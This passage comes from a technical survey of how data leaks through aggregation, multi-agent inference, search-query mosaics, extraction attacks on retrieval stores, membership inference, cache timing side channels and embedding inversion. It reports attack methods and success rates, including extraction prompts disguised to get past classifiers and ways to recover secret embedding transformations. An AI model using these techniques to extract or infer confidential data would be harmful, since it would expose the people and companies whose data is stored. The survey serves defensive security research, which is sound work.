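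The computer scientist T. Y. Lin described aggregation in terms of Denning's lattice. A set of items is a sensitive aggregate if its proper label is higher than the join of its members' labels:

label({a₁, …, aₙ}) > label(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ).

If the owner can list the sensitive combinations, raising the labels of a few items may protect every combination. Ashby and colleagues give the example of {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}, all of which contain A or F. If the owner labels those two items HIGH, nobody can assemble a whole combination from LOW data, and the other items stay available. Labelling C and F would work equally well, so the owner can leave whichever of A and C the staff need more LOW.

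### Large numbers of similar records

The standard example of cardinal aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, because people have to be able to call one another, but the whole book is classified.

No label on the entries can express this. If every entry is LOW, the label of any number of them together is

LOW ⊕ LOW ⊕ … ⊕ LOW = LOW,

so the lattice treats the whole book like a single line of it. If every entry is HIGH, people with LOW clearances can't look up a number. A separate table doesn't help either, because the book contains no further fact to put in it.

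The owner also has to know what the rule protects. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the agency wants to hide its total size, the strength of each department, or the names of people with special skills. They describe the same difficulty with a list of US Army organisations, which is classified even though information about each organisation is not, presumably to hide the Army's capacity to fight. Restricting only the combat units might not be enough, because someone could perhaps estimate that capacity from the communications units.

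For Acme's education records, Ashby and colleagues consider limits such as ten employees, a tenth of the staff, or everyone on one project. A count may be the wrong kind of limit, because the degrees of ten people on one project could reveal more than those of a hundred people chosen at random.

Designers have tried to enforce limits with ordinary permissions. Suppose a table has 1,000 records and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The designer divides the table into ten blocks of 100 and lets each user read three. Nobody can exceed the limit alone, but users can't read the other seven blocks, which may hold records they need. Four users with different blocks can also combine them to rebuild the whole table.

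Another approach labels the entire table HIGH and releases single records on request, as a telephone operator gives out one number at a time. The operator can ask why the caller wants it and will notice someone who asks for hundreds. This protects the collection well but is impractical when many people need records every day.

### A disputed compromise

Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers consider cardinal aggregation rules fundamentally unsound, citing a 1991 position paper by Catherine Meadows. Such a rule fits poorly with a lattice because it lets a person read any individual record but not all of them.

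Owners adopt such rules as a deliberate compromise. An organisation has to protect its information while letting employees do their jobs, keeping costs down and working with outsiders who have no clearance. Ashby and colleagues trace most cardinal rules to the conflict between protecting information and dealing efficiently with outsiders. For example, an army would struggle to order supplies if it classified every fact about every unit.

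This explains why owners want the rules, but it doesn't make the rules enforceable. Ashby and colleagues are not surprised that good mechanisms have been hard to find for a policy some people think is unsound. A cardinal rule is best understood as a way to make collection slower and easier to notice, but it can't offer the kind of guarantee that a label gives a single file.

### The Chinese Wall

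In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described a commercial policy that people often mistake for aggregation. Their example is a market analyst at a firm that advises many companies. The analyst may not advise one company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor, but may advise companies that do not compete. The analyst can start with any client's files. After opening one bank's files, the analyst can no longer open a rival bank's but can still open an oil company's.

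The Chinese Wall policy and a limit on how many records someone may collect both base access on what the person has already read. But a firm uses the Chinese Wall policy to prevent conflicts of interest, and two banks' files are no more sensitive together than apart. Ashby and colleagues compare the policy to a set of compartments where each person may enter only one and chooses it by opening the first file.

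An agent that serves several analysts would have to keep a separate history for each, because a file may be open to one analyst and closed to another.

### Histories of what people have read

A filter on each query cannot enforce a limit on a collection, because a patient user can stay below the limit on every query. Around 1990 the LOCK Data Views project tried to solve this with a database that would keep a history of the data it had used to answer LOW users. The database would handle several security levels and run on LOCK, a computer system designed to meet the US government's highest security rating. When the answers added up to something sensitive, the database would raise the label of the new result, the file, or the program asking.

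Ashby and colleagues see one side benefit, which is that people may not try to collect restricted information if they expect the system to notice. They also list several weaknesses:

- Checking every query against all earlier ones may be too cumbersome for practical use.
- The history reveals only violations that leave a recognisable pattern in the records.
- Someone has to decide how long to keep the history. If the system deletes it after six months, a user can start again, and if the system never deletes it, the history keeps growing.
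- Users can collude, with each of them retrieving part of the collection.

In 1994 Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia proposed a more precise kind of accounting. The owner names a sensitive collection and sets a threshold T for it. For each user u, the system remembers which records in the collection the user has already seen, and it answers a query q only if

|Seen(u) ∪ Result(q)| ≤ T.

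The system counts distinct records, so looking up the same colleague ten times counts as one. A limit also applies to queries that describe the restricted records differently. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on the list of people in Building 1 also covers queries about Division A. Motro and colleagues worked out the method only for single tables and simple queries. The method does not address collusion, so m users who pool their results can collect up to m × T records.

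Agents complicate this accounting because they can read records that the user never sees. An agent may fetch fifty records to answer one question and mention a single name. Counting all fifty would soon exhaust the user's allowance, while counting only the one it named would ignore what the answer implies about the rest. If the agent uses a single service account for all employees, the access history may not show which employee asked.

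Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and name limits on aggregation as one of the main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents. Tallam asks more generally whether a user who may read each source separately may also see a result that an agent has combined from them, and finds no established mechanism for deciding this.

### Facts spread over several agents

A company may give different agents different data so that no single agent can reveal much. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested what happens when one person questions all the agents. In one of their examples, one agent knows which customer has which identification number, another knows what each number bought, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who asks all three can learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol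 test, and can infer that he is probably checking himself for heart trouble.

This is data association because the sensitive item is the link between a name and a health condition. Acme protected its link by keeping it in one restricted table. Here no table holds the link, and the questioner rebuilds it by matching ID numbers that the tables share.

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios in which reaching the conclusion required several agents. The conclusion was sensitive in some scenarios and harmless in others. Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B played the questioner and received a correct plan for what to ask, so the experiment measured how much the agents would reveal to a questioner who already had one. The table gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, followed by the percentage of harmless ones in which it succeeded. A good defence keeps both high.

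| What the answering agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also received a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also received the earlier queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
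| Voted several times alone, with one vote enough to refuse | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Pooled their histories and voted together | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Adding the query history is the closest counterpart to LOCK Data Views. It helped GPT-5 a great deal and Gemini a little, but Qwen did slightly worse with it. A history is useful only if whatever reads it can recognise a dangerous pattern, and each agent's own history may contain only one harmless question.

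When the agents estimated the questioner's aims, they blocked most attacks, but Qwen and Gemini also refused many harmless requests. Pooling the histories gave a better balance. A single agent's vote was enough to refuse a question, yet harmless questions succeeded about as often as with no defence. The questioner still reached the sensitive conclusion in 10% to 14% of the scenarios.

These results probably overstate how well the defences would work in a company. Patil and colleagues told the agents which combinations were sensitive, whereas a company would have to work that out. They also used a single questioner. If two colluding employees divided the questions between them, each would leave a short history, and the agents would have to guess that the two belonged together.

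### What a search provider can piece together

An agent can also leak a collection through its web searches, without answering anyone. Research agents often read a company's private files and search the public web during the same task, and the search provider sees every query. A series of queries can reveal what the agent has read even when each one reveals little. Lawyers and intelligence officials call this the mosaic effect.

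*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) measured the effect with 1,001 research tasks. Each task is a chain of questions in which one answer supplies a detail for the next, and most chains switch between invented company documents and a fixed collection of web pages. In one case, an agent searches twice for online traffic growth at a grocery chain, Lee's Market, in 2020. It then searches for something else that equalled 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can conclude that Lee's Market's traffic grew by 15%, a figure that appeared only in the company's files.

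A second language model served as the observer. It was given only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to state private facts or answer questions about them. Gurung and colleagues counted a leak if the observer got any fact wholly or partly right. With the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, the observer succeeded in 34.0% of tasks. Telling the agent to avoid revealing private information in its searches lowered the rate to 25.5%, but the effect of such instructions varied widely across six models.

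Training the agent only to solve more tasks made it leak more, partly because it learned to search more often. Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty to the training. A classifier estimated the probability P that a set of queries would leak something. For each new batch of queries w, the training calculated

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5)),

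where W is the new batch together with recent earlier ones. The penalty was the larger of the two costs. Suppose a batch has a leak probability of 0.2 alone, the earlier queries have 0.3, and all of them together have 0.8. The direct cost is zero, but the mosaic cost is 0.3, so the agent learns to avoid a query that would complete the picture.

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak |
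|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained with the privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Privacy penalty and an instruction to protect private data | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Privacy penalty, with software removing every name from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The agent trained with the penalty made more web queries per task than the original model (5.1 versus 3.8), but it named the company in 16.8% of them, compared with the original's 42.9%.

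The remaining leakage depends on how capable the observer is. The model that judged these results had also supplied the labels for training the classifier. When Gurung and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge 100 of the tasks, it found leaks from the privacy-trained agent in 14.3% of them, compared with 7.3% for the original judge. Both judges found far more leaks in the other versions. The observer in these tests saw every query from one task, separated from all others. A real search provider might not have that view, but it could compare queries from many tasks over several months, which the tests do not cover.

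### Why approving each action is not enough

Many companies protect agents by having software approve or refuse each tool call. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, argue that a series of approved actions can still break a policy, and that for one type of policy no better check on single runs would help. Their example is a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free. The assistant can also see why the user is busy at other times, which it may not share. The argument runs as follows:

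1. A guard that approves actions sees one run of the agent at a time.
2. Some policies limit what a disclosure may depend on. The times that the assistant offers may depend on which slots are free, but not on the reasons why other slots are busy.
3. This kind of dependence appears only when someone compares runs. Suppose that a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the calendar is the same except that the busy slot holds a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots were free both times, so the change must have come from the hidden reason.
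4. Each run is acceptable alone, because offering slot 10 is allowed and so is offering slot 11.
5. A guard that never stops an acceptable run therefore can't stop either of them, and it misses every violation of this kind.

In their notation, low(t) is the ordinary input to a run t, hi(t) is the sensitive material the agent can read, and obs(t) is what it discloses. D picks out the part of the sensitive material that the purpose allows it to use, and α picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy. For any two runs t and t′, the policy requires that

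if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

This is noninterference with an allowance for declassified data. A single run always satisfies it, because any run agrees with itself. This makes the proof short, and it applies to any guard, whatever model or rule it uses.

The conclusion assumes that the guard never stops an acceptable run. A guard that tolerates false alarms could block every message after the assistant had read the reasons in the calendar, which is roughly what a strict label on the context does. This would prevent the leak but also block most useful replies. The conclusion also assumes that the assistant has some freedom of choice. If the company required the earliest free slot every time, checking a single run would be enough.

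Pandey and colleagues describe other options. An auditor can compare runs afterwards, or a monitor can compare them while the agent works. Because language models choose partly at random, two runs may differ by chance, so the comparison gives only statistical evidence. The company can also have the assistant write its reply from the free and busy times alone, without the reasons. This resembles Denning's remedy for databases, in which the answer comes from an authorised view. Writing the reply this way requires an extra run and loses whatever the hidden information might have contributed.

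To test the theory's prediction, Pandey and colleagues had nine models judge ten versions of the scheduling case three times each. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one step in three trials. All nine stopped an obvious violation every time. When shown both runs side by side, eight recognised the problem in all 30 trials, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in 17. The researchers also read the designs of six published protections for agents, including Fides and CaMeL, and found that none compares runs. They did not run the software.

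A theorem about guards does not show that agents leak in this way. Pandey and colleagues found no leak when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling runs. An early analysis seemed to show one, but the difference was in how often a particular word appeared. The assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions.

The scheduling case is strictly an implicit flow, since no collection builds up in it. In another of their experiments, which is closer to cardinal aggregation, an agent shared calendar information in several steps. Each step was permitted, but the user had consented to only a limited total. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose made no real difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that added up everything disclosed so far prevented all violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.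 Google's Gemma 4 never exceeded the total, even without a guard.

The cumulative guard applies the idea behind LOCK Data Views to a single task. Most of the old weaknesses disappear because the history is short, covers one agent, and requires no decision about how long to keep it. They return when the limit has to hold for weeks or across several users.

### Copying a store through its answers

People can also try to copy the document store behind an agent by asking it questions. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks of this kind on fourteen language models. Each attack made 200 queries against collections of scientific, medical and financial texts and Enron emails. The attacker had no special access and saw only the replies. Each attack's score was the number of different passages it extracted, as a share of the most that 200 queries could have fetched,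 so the scores don't show what fraction of a whole store an attacker could copy.

No attack worked well everywhere. One called PoR extracted 88.3% of the possible passages from the Enron emails when the system used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% when it used DeepSeek-V3. Another attack, RAG-Thief, extracted 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

Zhang and colleagues explain the differences with a product:

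leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate.

Coverage is the share of possible passages that the queries bring into the context, and the trigger rate is the share of queries after which the model repeats the retrieved passages. Multiplying the two estimates the leakage. For PoR with Gemini, coverage was 88.4% and the trigger rate was 100%, so the product almost exactly matches the measured leakage. With DeepSeek, coverage was still 75.4%, but the model repeated passages after only 12.0% of the queries. The product is 9.0%, a little above the measured 6.8%.

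Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (r = 0.578). Systems that stuck more closely to their documents also leaked more. Summarising the passages before the model saw them reduced leakage but made the answers less faithful to the sources. A company therefore can't assume that improving its agent will make the store harder to copy.

In one test, a classifier that screened incoming requests cut five of the six attacks to below 1%. Zhang and colleagues then disguised the requests as ordinary tasks, and up to 59.6% of the possible passages got past the same classifier. When they added a second check that compared the answer with the retrieved text, as much as 30.0% still got through.

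Systems that store a knowledge graph have a different weakness. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built graphs from Enron emails and from conversations between doctors and patients. Compared with ordinary retrieval systems, the graph systems leaked less of the original text but more of the people and things mentioned in it and the relationships between them. Simple defences helped only a little. Summarising, for example, reduced leakage when the attacker had no particular target, but could increase it when the attacker asked about a specific person, because the summary kept the important details.

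*Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that automates the process. The program records what it has found and alternates between searching for new parts of the graph and exploring those already found. Within a fixed number of queries, it recovered up to 90% of the entities and relationships in graphs of medical, agricultural and literary texts. Each relationship is a data association that the software has already worked out and stored, so the attacker doesn't have to match records from separate tables.

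### Where the comparison with the telephone book fails

A document store copied through its answers resembles the telephone book, because a user who may ask any single question ends up with the whole collection. But cardinal aggregation is an analogy here, and it fails in several ways.

A cardinal rule assumes that an owner has judged each record harmless. Nobody made that judgment in these experiments, and for some of the collections it would have been wrong. A conversation between a doctor and a patient is sensitive on its own, so extracting even one is direct disclosure, and the right defence is a permission check on each passage.

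LeakDojo also differs in counting copied passages regardless of which ones they are, whereas Acme's rule protects a particular secret. A few well-chosen education records might reveal that secret while hundreds of others reveal nothing. Counting passages suits a company that sells access to its database, because its loss grows with the share that a competitor copies, but the count is little help in judging whether the copied passages reveal a particular secret.

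Finally, the attacks had to make the model repeat its context, and a classifier can sometimes detect such requests. Someone who collects a telephone book by looking up one colleague at a time never makes an unusual request. An organization could detect this only by reviewing everything that person has looked up, and that review would not reveal a group of colleagues who had divided the alphabet among themselves.

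## Existence, timing and embeddings as leaks outside the answer

A system can leak restricted information without putting any of it in an answer. An error message may show that a hidden record exists, and an unusually fast reply may show that someone else has already used a certain text. Anyone who can read the search index may be able to recover documents from their embeddings.

### A name that is already taken

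Databases usually require every record to have a unique identifier, the primary key. Suppose a fleet database uses ships' names as keys and holds a HIGH record for a warship called Defiant. A LOW clerk tries to register a new supply ship with the same name. An ordinary database would reject the entry because the key is taken, and the clerk would learn that a hidden Defiant exists.

The name comes from Barbara Blaustein and others' companion volume to the report by Ashby and colleagues, in the same NCSC series. Jajodia and Sandhu (1991), in *Toward a Multilevel Secure Relational Data Model*, explain that such rejections can also serve as a covert channel. A HIGH program adds or deletes a record, and a LOW program then tries to use the same key. Each attempt passes one bit to the LOW program, depending on whether it is rejected.

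The database could accept the clerk's entry and overwrite the HIGH record, but this would destroy data the clerk cannot see. A HIGH user who wants to change a LOW record has a similar problem. If the database makes the change at LOW, HIGH information flows down. If it also raises the record's label, LOW users see the record disappear, the same signal as in Sandhu's example of an upgraded file. Refusing the change leaks nothing, but it stops the user from doing legitimate work.

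Polyinstantiation solves this by storing both versions. The database treats the label as part of the key, so a LOW Defiant and a HIGH Defiant can exist together. LOW users see only their own version, while HIGH users see both:

| Ship | Task | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defiant | Repair | Talos | HIGH |
| Defiant | (blank) | Talos | LOW |

This approach leaves HIGH users unsure what the database means. If an enemy attacks Talos, an officer looking for nearby ships cannot tell whether the table describes two ships or one. The LOW record might describe a different ship, or it might be a cover story, an outdated entry or a mistake. One early design, SeaView, made this worse. When a user changed both a ship's task and its destination, the database added a record for every combination of old and new values, including combinations that had never been true.

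Some researchers concluded that a database should store two versions only when a HIGH user asks for a cover story. In one example, a flight carries alien spacecraft debris, and a blank cargo field would make the ground staff curious, so a HIGH user enters "weather balloon debris" for them to see. The secret is better protected, but the database contains a deliberately false entry that other LOW users may rely on.

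### Refusals that confirm a document exists

An agent can reveal that a hidden document exists in the same way as the fleet database. If an employee asks about office closures and the agent replies that it cannot share the Leeds closure plan, the employee learns that there is one. If an agent tries to save a file in a folder the user cannot open and reports that the name is taken, the leak is almost exactly the same as in the clerk's case.

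Under Denning's condition for database answers, the agent's reply has to match the one the user would get if the restricted document were not there, so the agent would say that it found nothing. A system that applies permissions during the search does this without special instruction, because the model never receives the document or its title. The reply may reveal that the document exists when a part of the system that has information about it explains the refusal, such as a filter that runs after the search or a model whose prompt lists forbidden subjects.

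Hiding a document's existence also means that an employee with a good reason to read the closure plan will not know to request access. A company might reasonably reveal the titles of some restricted documents for this reason, but those titles then need their own labels.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

An agent can reveal what is in its store even if it never mentions its sources. In membership inference, a tester who already has a document, or knows much of its content, uses the system's replies to work out whether the store contains it. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) gives patient records, contracts and internal compliance documents as examples of documents whose presence alone may be confidential. A record in a cancer clinic's store suggests that the patient has cancer.

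A working permission filter prevents this for documents the tester may not read, because those documents cannot affect the reply. The test matters when an operator deliberately lets an agent answer from documents that its users cannot open. For example, a medical assistant might use other patients' records to answer a question about symptoms.

The usual way to test whether a store contains a document is to give the system part of the document and compare its reply with the rest. If the document is there, the search will probably find it, and the reply will resemble the missing part more closely than it would if the model answered without the document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the result as a membership score, which the tester compares with a threshold.

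Li, Liu and colleagues published one of the first of these tests in *Generating Is Believing* (2024). They scored each reply on how many word sequences it shared with the document and on how much probability the model assigned to the reply's words. They measured success with ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document from the store scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

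Their test scored between 0.765 and 0.893 across five models and two collections of questions. Four older tests scored only 0.485 to 0.576 because they were designed to detect a model's training data, and the model had not trained on the stored documents. Asking the system whether it had the document, an earlier method from Anderson and colleagues, scored 0.761 to 0.854.

Li and colleagues conclude that their test gets past three defences, but their measurements clearly support this for only one. Reordering the retrieved passages left a clear signal, with scores of 0.587 to 0.697. When software reworded the question before the search, the score fell to between 0.511 and 0.606. Telling the model to summarise and not repeat what it retrieved had a similar effect.

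Later tests are harder to notice. *E-MIA* (2026) turns a document's details into exam-style questions and grades the answers. The questions look like ordinary reading comprehension. The tester needs only the replies, whereas Li and colleagues also used the model's word probabilities. The method in *Five Queries Are Enough* needs only five questions. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) found that a tester may need only a paraphrase of the stored text. Combining the results of several prompts substantially reduced the leak from one of their two attacks.

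The same kind of test works on images. Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, put half of their test images into a store, then showed each image to the system and asked whether it matched a retrieved one. With exact copies, the F1 score ranged from 0.893 to 0.993, depending on the model and the images.

Average F1 fell to 0.60 when the stored images were rotated. That figure alone is weak evidence of a leak, because someone who always answered yes would score 0.67. If the image was in the system, the attacker could also ask for its stored caption. The models returned the exact caption for an average of 41% of medical images and 75% of simpler ones. Someone with an unnamed scan could use this to find the notes attached to it. Placing the user's image before the retrieved images in the prompt, instead of after them, substantially reduced the leak.

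### A formal limit on what one document can reveal

Defences against particular tests may fail against the next one. Differential privacy instead limits every possible test, by limiting how much any one document can affect a system's output. Let D be a store, and let D′ be the same store with one document added or removed. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

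Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. When ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing a document changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If both numbers were zero, every output would be equally likely with or without the document, which is noninterference for that document.

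Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, explains what this means for a membership test. A test can miss a document that is there, with probability α, or report one that isn't, with probability β. Differential privacy guarantees that

α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same with α and β exchanged. If the two errors are equally likely and δ is zero, each must have a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε).

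| ε | Largest factor by which an output's probability can change | Lowest possible error rate of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.005% |

At ε = 10, which is common in research on private retrieval, the guarantee would permit a test that errs only once in 22,000 tries. A real system may leak much less than the guarantee allows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Private-RAG* that a total budget of 10 effectively protected their system against a strong membership test. But that result covers only one test, and the formal guarantee is still weak.

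### What private retrieval costs

Differential privacy requires enough random noise to hide the effect of any one document. DPSparseVoteRAG splits the retrieved documents into groups, and the model proposes the next word of the answer from each group separately. Each proposal counts as a vote, and the software adds noise to the vote. Each document can change only one group's vote. To conserve the privacy budget, the software first checks whether the groups agree with what the model would have written without any documents, and it holds a private vote only if they do not.

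This works best when many documents support the same answer. If only one contract contains the answer, its group will probably lose the vote. This is deliberate, because an answer that depends on a single document reveals that the document exists. An office assistant used to look things up in particular files therefore cannot both do its job and keep a small ε.

According to Zhang, DPSparseVoteRAG mostly gives better answers than a model without retrieval only when ε is at least 10 per answer. Another scheme, DP-KSA, starts to do so at an ε of about 2. It uses the documents only to choose keywords privately, and the model then writes the answer from those keywords. Liu and colleagues report that adding differential privacy when the software builds the store cut the accuracy of a membership test from 70.22% to 53.60%, while the system's accuracy on its ordinary task fell by 2.6%.

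Budgets add up over repeated questions. Under the simplest rule, T answers with a budget of ε each have a total budget of Tε. A hundred answers at ε = 10 add up to 1,000, as *ScoreShield* (2026) also notes, and the resulting limit of e^1000 is too large to be useful. More careful accounting helps only when each answer's budget is small. Zhang calculates that for a hundred answers the best general method lowers the total from 100 to about 83.5 at ε = 1 each, but only from 200 to 199.6 at ε = 2.

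Wu and colleagues avoid this growth with MURAG, a system that gives each document its own privacy budget. MURAG deducts from that budget only when the document's relevance to a question passes a threshold, and it stops using the document when the budget runs out. The total ε across all answers then depends on how often any one document is used, rather than on the number of questions. In tests with three small models, MURAG answered hundreds of questions within a total ε of about 10, and its answers remained reasonably useful.

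Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, reports that the budget of 10 behind that result allowed each document to be used once. This was enough for the unrelated questions in two of the tests, because most documents were relevant to only one or two questions. In a company, a report that many people ask about would become unavailable after the first question. For related questions, Wu and colleagues made a second version that uses part of the budget to choose a relevance threshold for each question, so that fewer documents use up their budget on answers they did not contribute to.

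DP-SynRAG, another scheme in Zhang's survey, uses its whole privacy budget (ε = 10) in advance to generate an artificial store from the private documents. The agent searches only that store, so people can ask any number of questions without adding to the leak, but answers can't include details that the artificial store lost.

These figures also overstate the protection for a person with many documents, because each guarantee covers only one document. Zhang calculates that for a patient with twenty records, ε = 10 per document guarantees only ε = 200 for the patient. One of the main medical test collections treats each patient-doctor conversation as a separate document, and the studies that use it do not report how many conversations each person had.

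Showing sources also breaks the guarantee. An agent can display a document from the store only if the document is there, so displaying it proves membership. The formula allows this with a probability of at most δ, whatever the value of ε. Workplace agents often show their sources so that users can check the answers, and a store with this feature cannot have a meaningful guarantee unless the system removes identifying text from the citations.

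### What a fast reply reveals

Response times can reveal what other people have asked. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and the software that runs the model keeps the intermediate results in a key-value cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the software reuses those results and the reply starts sooner. When several customers or employees share the cache, a fast reply shows that someone has already submitted that text.

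Suppose Ana's agent has read a restructuring plan, and Ben can guess how the agent's prompt began. Ben submits his guess and times the reply. A permission check on the plan does not stop him, because he never asks to open it. This is a side channel because nobody at HIGH intends to send him a signal.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier studies in which attackers used such timing to reconstruct other people's prompts. One study reported an average success rate of 89%, and another 95% to 99%, depending on what the attacker already knew. The attacks needed roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Random delays are a poor defence, because an attacker can repeat the measurement until the timing difference becomes clear.

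Retrieval seemed to offer some protection because a prompt usually begins with text specific to the user, such as earlier conversation, and the retrieved passages come later. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* that when an attacker guessed a passage correctly but got the beginning of the prompt wrong, the timing difference shrank from 17.68 milliseconds to 0.06 milliseconds, too little to detect.

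But newer software can reuse the stored computation for a passage wherever the passage appears in a prompt. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that this brings the leak back, because the time needed to join the stored pieces depends on the hidden text around them. An attacker could work out the length of that text and then parts of its content, succeeding up to 100% of the time when there were few possibilities to choose from. They propose padding the text to standard lengths and making the joining step take a fixed time, which removed the measurable timing difference with little loss of speed.

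The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user. This stops people from detecting one another's text but loses much of the computation that sharing a cache saves. Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to share only text that appears harmless. It treats all new text as private at first. Fixed rules and a small language model check for sensitive content, and the main model judges the difficult cases, which are fewer than 8% of requests. Text that passes becomes shareable, but SafeKV makes it private again if the pattern of reuse looks like an attack.

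In long conversations with one large model from Alibaba, separate caches increased the delay before the first word by 50.41% compared with full sharing, while SafeKV increased it by 11.74%. With DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118% and 34.28%. On average, attackers could not reliably tell stored text from new text in more than 94% of the periods tested.

SafeKV's monitoring is meant to cut off repeated attempts in the remaining cases. But the tests used personal details such as names and account numbers, so they do not show whether SafeKV would recognise a confidential business plan that contains no such details. A company that needs firm separation between permission levels would be safer with separate caches.

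### Embeddings still contain the text

An embedding preserves so much of a passage's meaning that researchers have trained models to turn embeddings back into text. This process, called embedding inversion, gives outside database providers and anyone who steals a copy of the index a way to read the documents. Under Denning's rule for computed results, an embedding must be labeled at least as restrictively as the text it came from.

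In published tests reported by Liu and colleagues, one such model, Vec2Text, recovered text from unprotected embeddings with a BLEU score of 83. BLEU measures overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 100. Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings lowered the score to 12. Deleting a document may not remove the risk, because some databases only mark its embedding as deleted. Until the operator rebuilds the index, the embedding stays there, where someone can still invert it.

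In a test on clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered almost nothing even from unprotected embeddings, scoring 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a model that handled medical language poorly. An attacker with a model trained on clinical notes might recover much more.

### Secret transformations

Some designers hope that transforming embeddings differently for each access policy will hide the text as well as keep the policies apart, as long as the transformations stay secret. If the transformation is a rotation, a trusted server applies it to each document's embedding before storing it, and to a user's question in the same way. If R is the rotation for a policy, e a document's embedding and q a question's, then

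(Re) · (Rq) = e · q.

The similarity between question and document does not change, so the search still works. Documents under another policy have a different rotation and no longer look similar to the question.

Steve Nouyep, Maxime Puys and Sébastien Salva tested three published methods of this general kind, and a combination of two of them, in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (November 2026). The transformations separated policies completely, and none of the returned passages were unauthorised. Without any access control, every question returned at least one unauthorised passage, and about 86% of all returned passages were unauthorised.

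The embeddings themselves were much less secure. A tester with enough pairs of original and transformed embeddings can work out the secret transformation. With 200 to 400 pairs, testers could undo it well enough that searches returned at least 80% of the correct top ten results. Larger embeddings did not make this harder, because most of the variation lies in relatively few directions. Nouyep and colleagues measured search results rather than text recovery, for which an attacker would still need an inversion model.

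The same pairs let an attacker forge questions that the database accepts under someone else's policy. The attack took 200 to 1,800 pairs, and for most methods the number rose with the size of the embedding. One method was weaker because it used the same rotation for every policy and added only a constant marker to tell them apart. A user could learn the rotation from documents they were allowed to read, and then needed just one pair from the other policy to forge questions under it.

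Nouyep and colleagues assume a strong attacker who gets the matched pairs by colluding with the database provider and can query the database without going through the trusted server. They suggest that the server authenticate every query and that operators change the secret transformations regularly, but they have not tested either measure.

A provider could tell which documents share a policy without any matched pairs. Unprotected embeddings tend to cluster around a common centre, and each secret transformation moves that centre to a different place. Standard clustering software, given only the stored embeddings, grouped them by policy almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement. It scored about zero on unprotected embeddings. A provider could therefore count the documents under each policy and track each group's growth without being able to read any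 of them.
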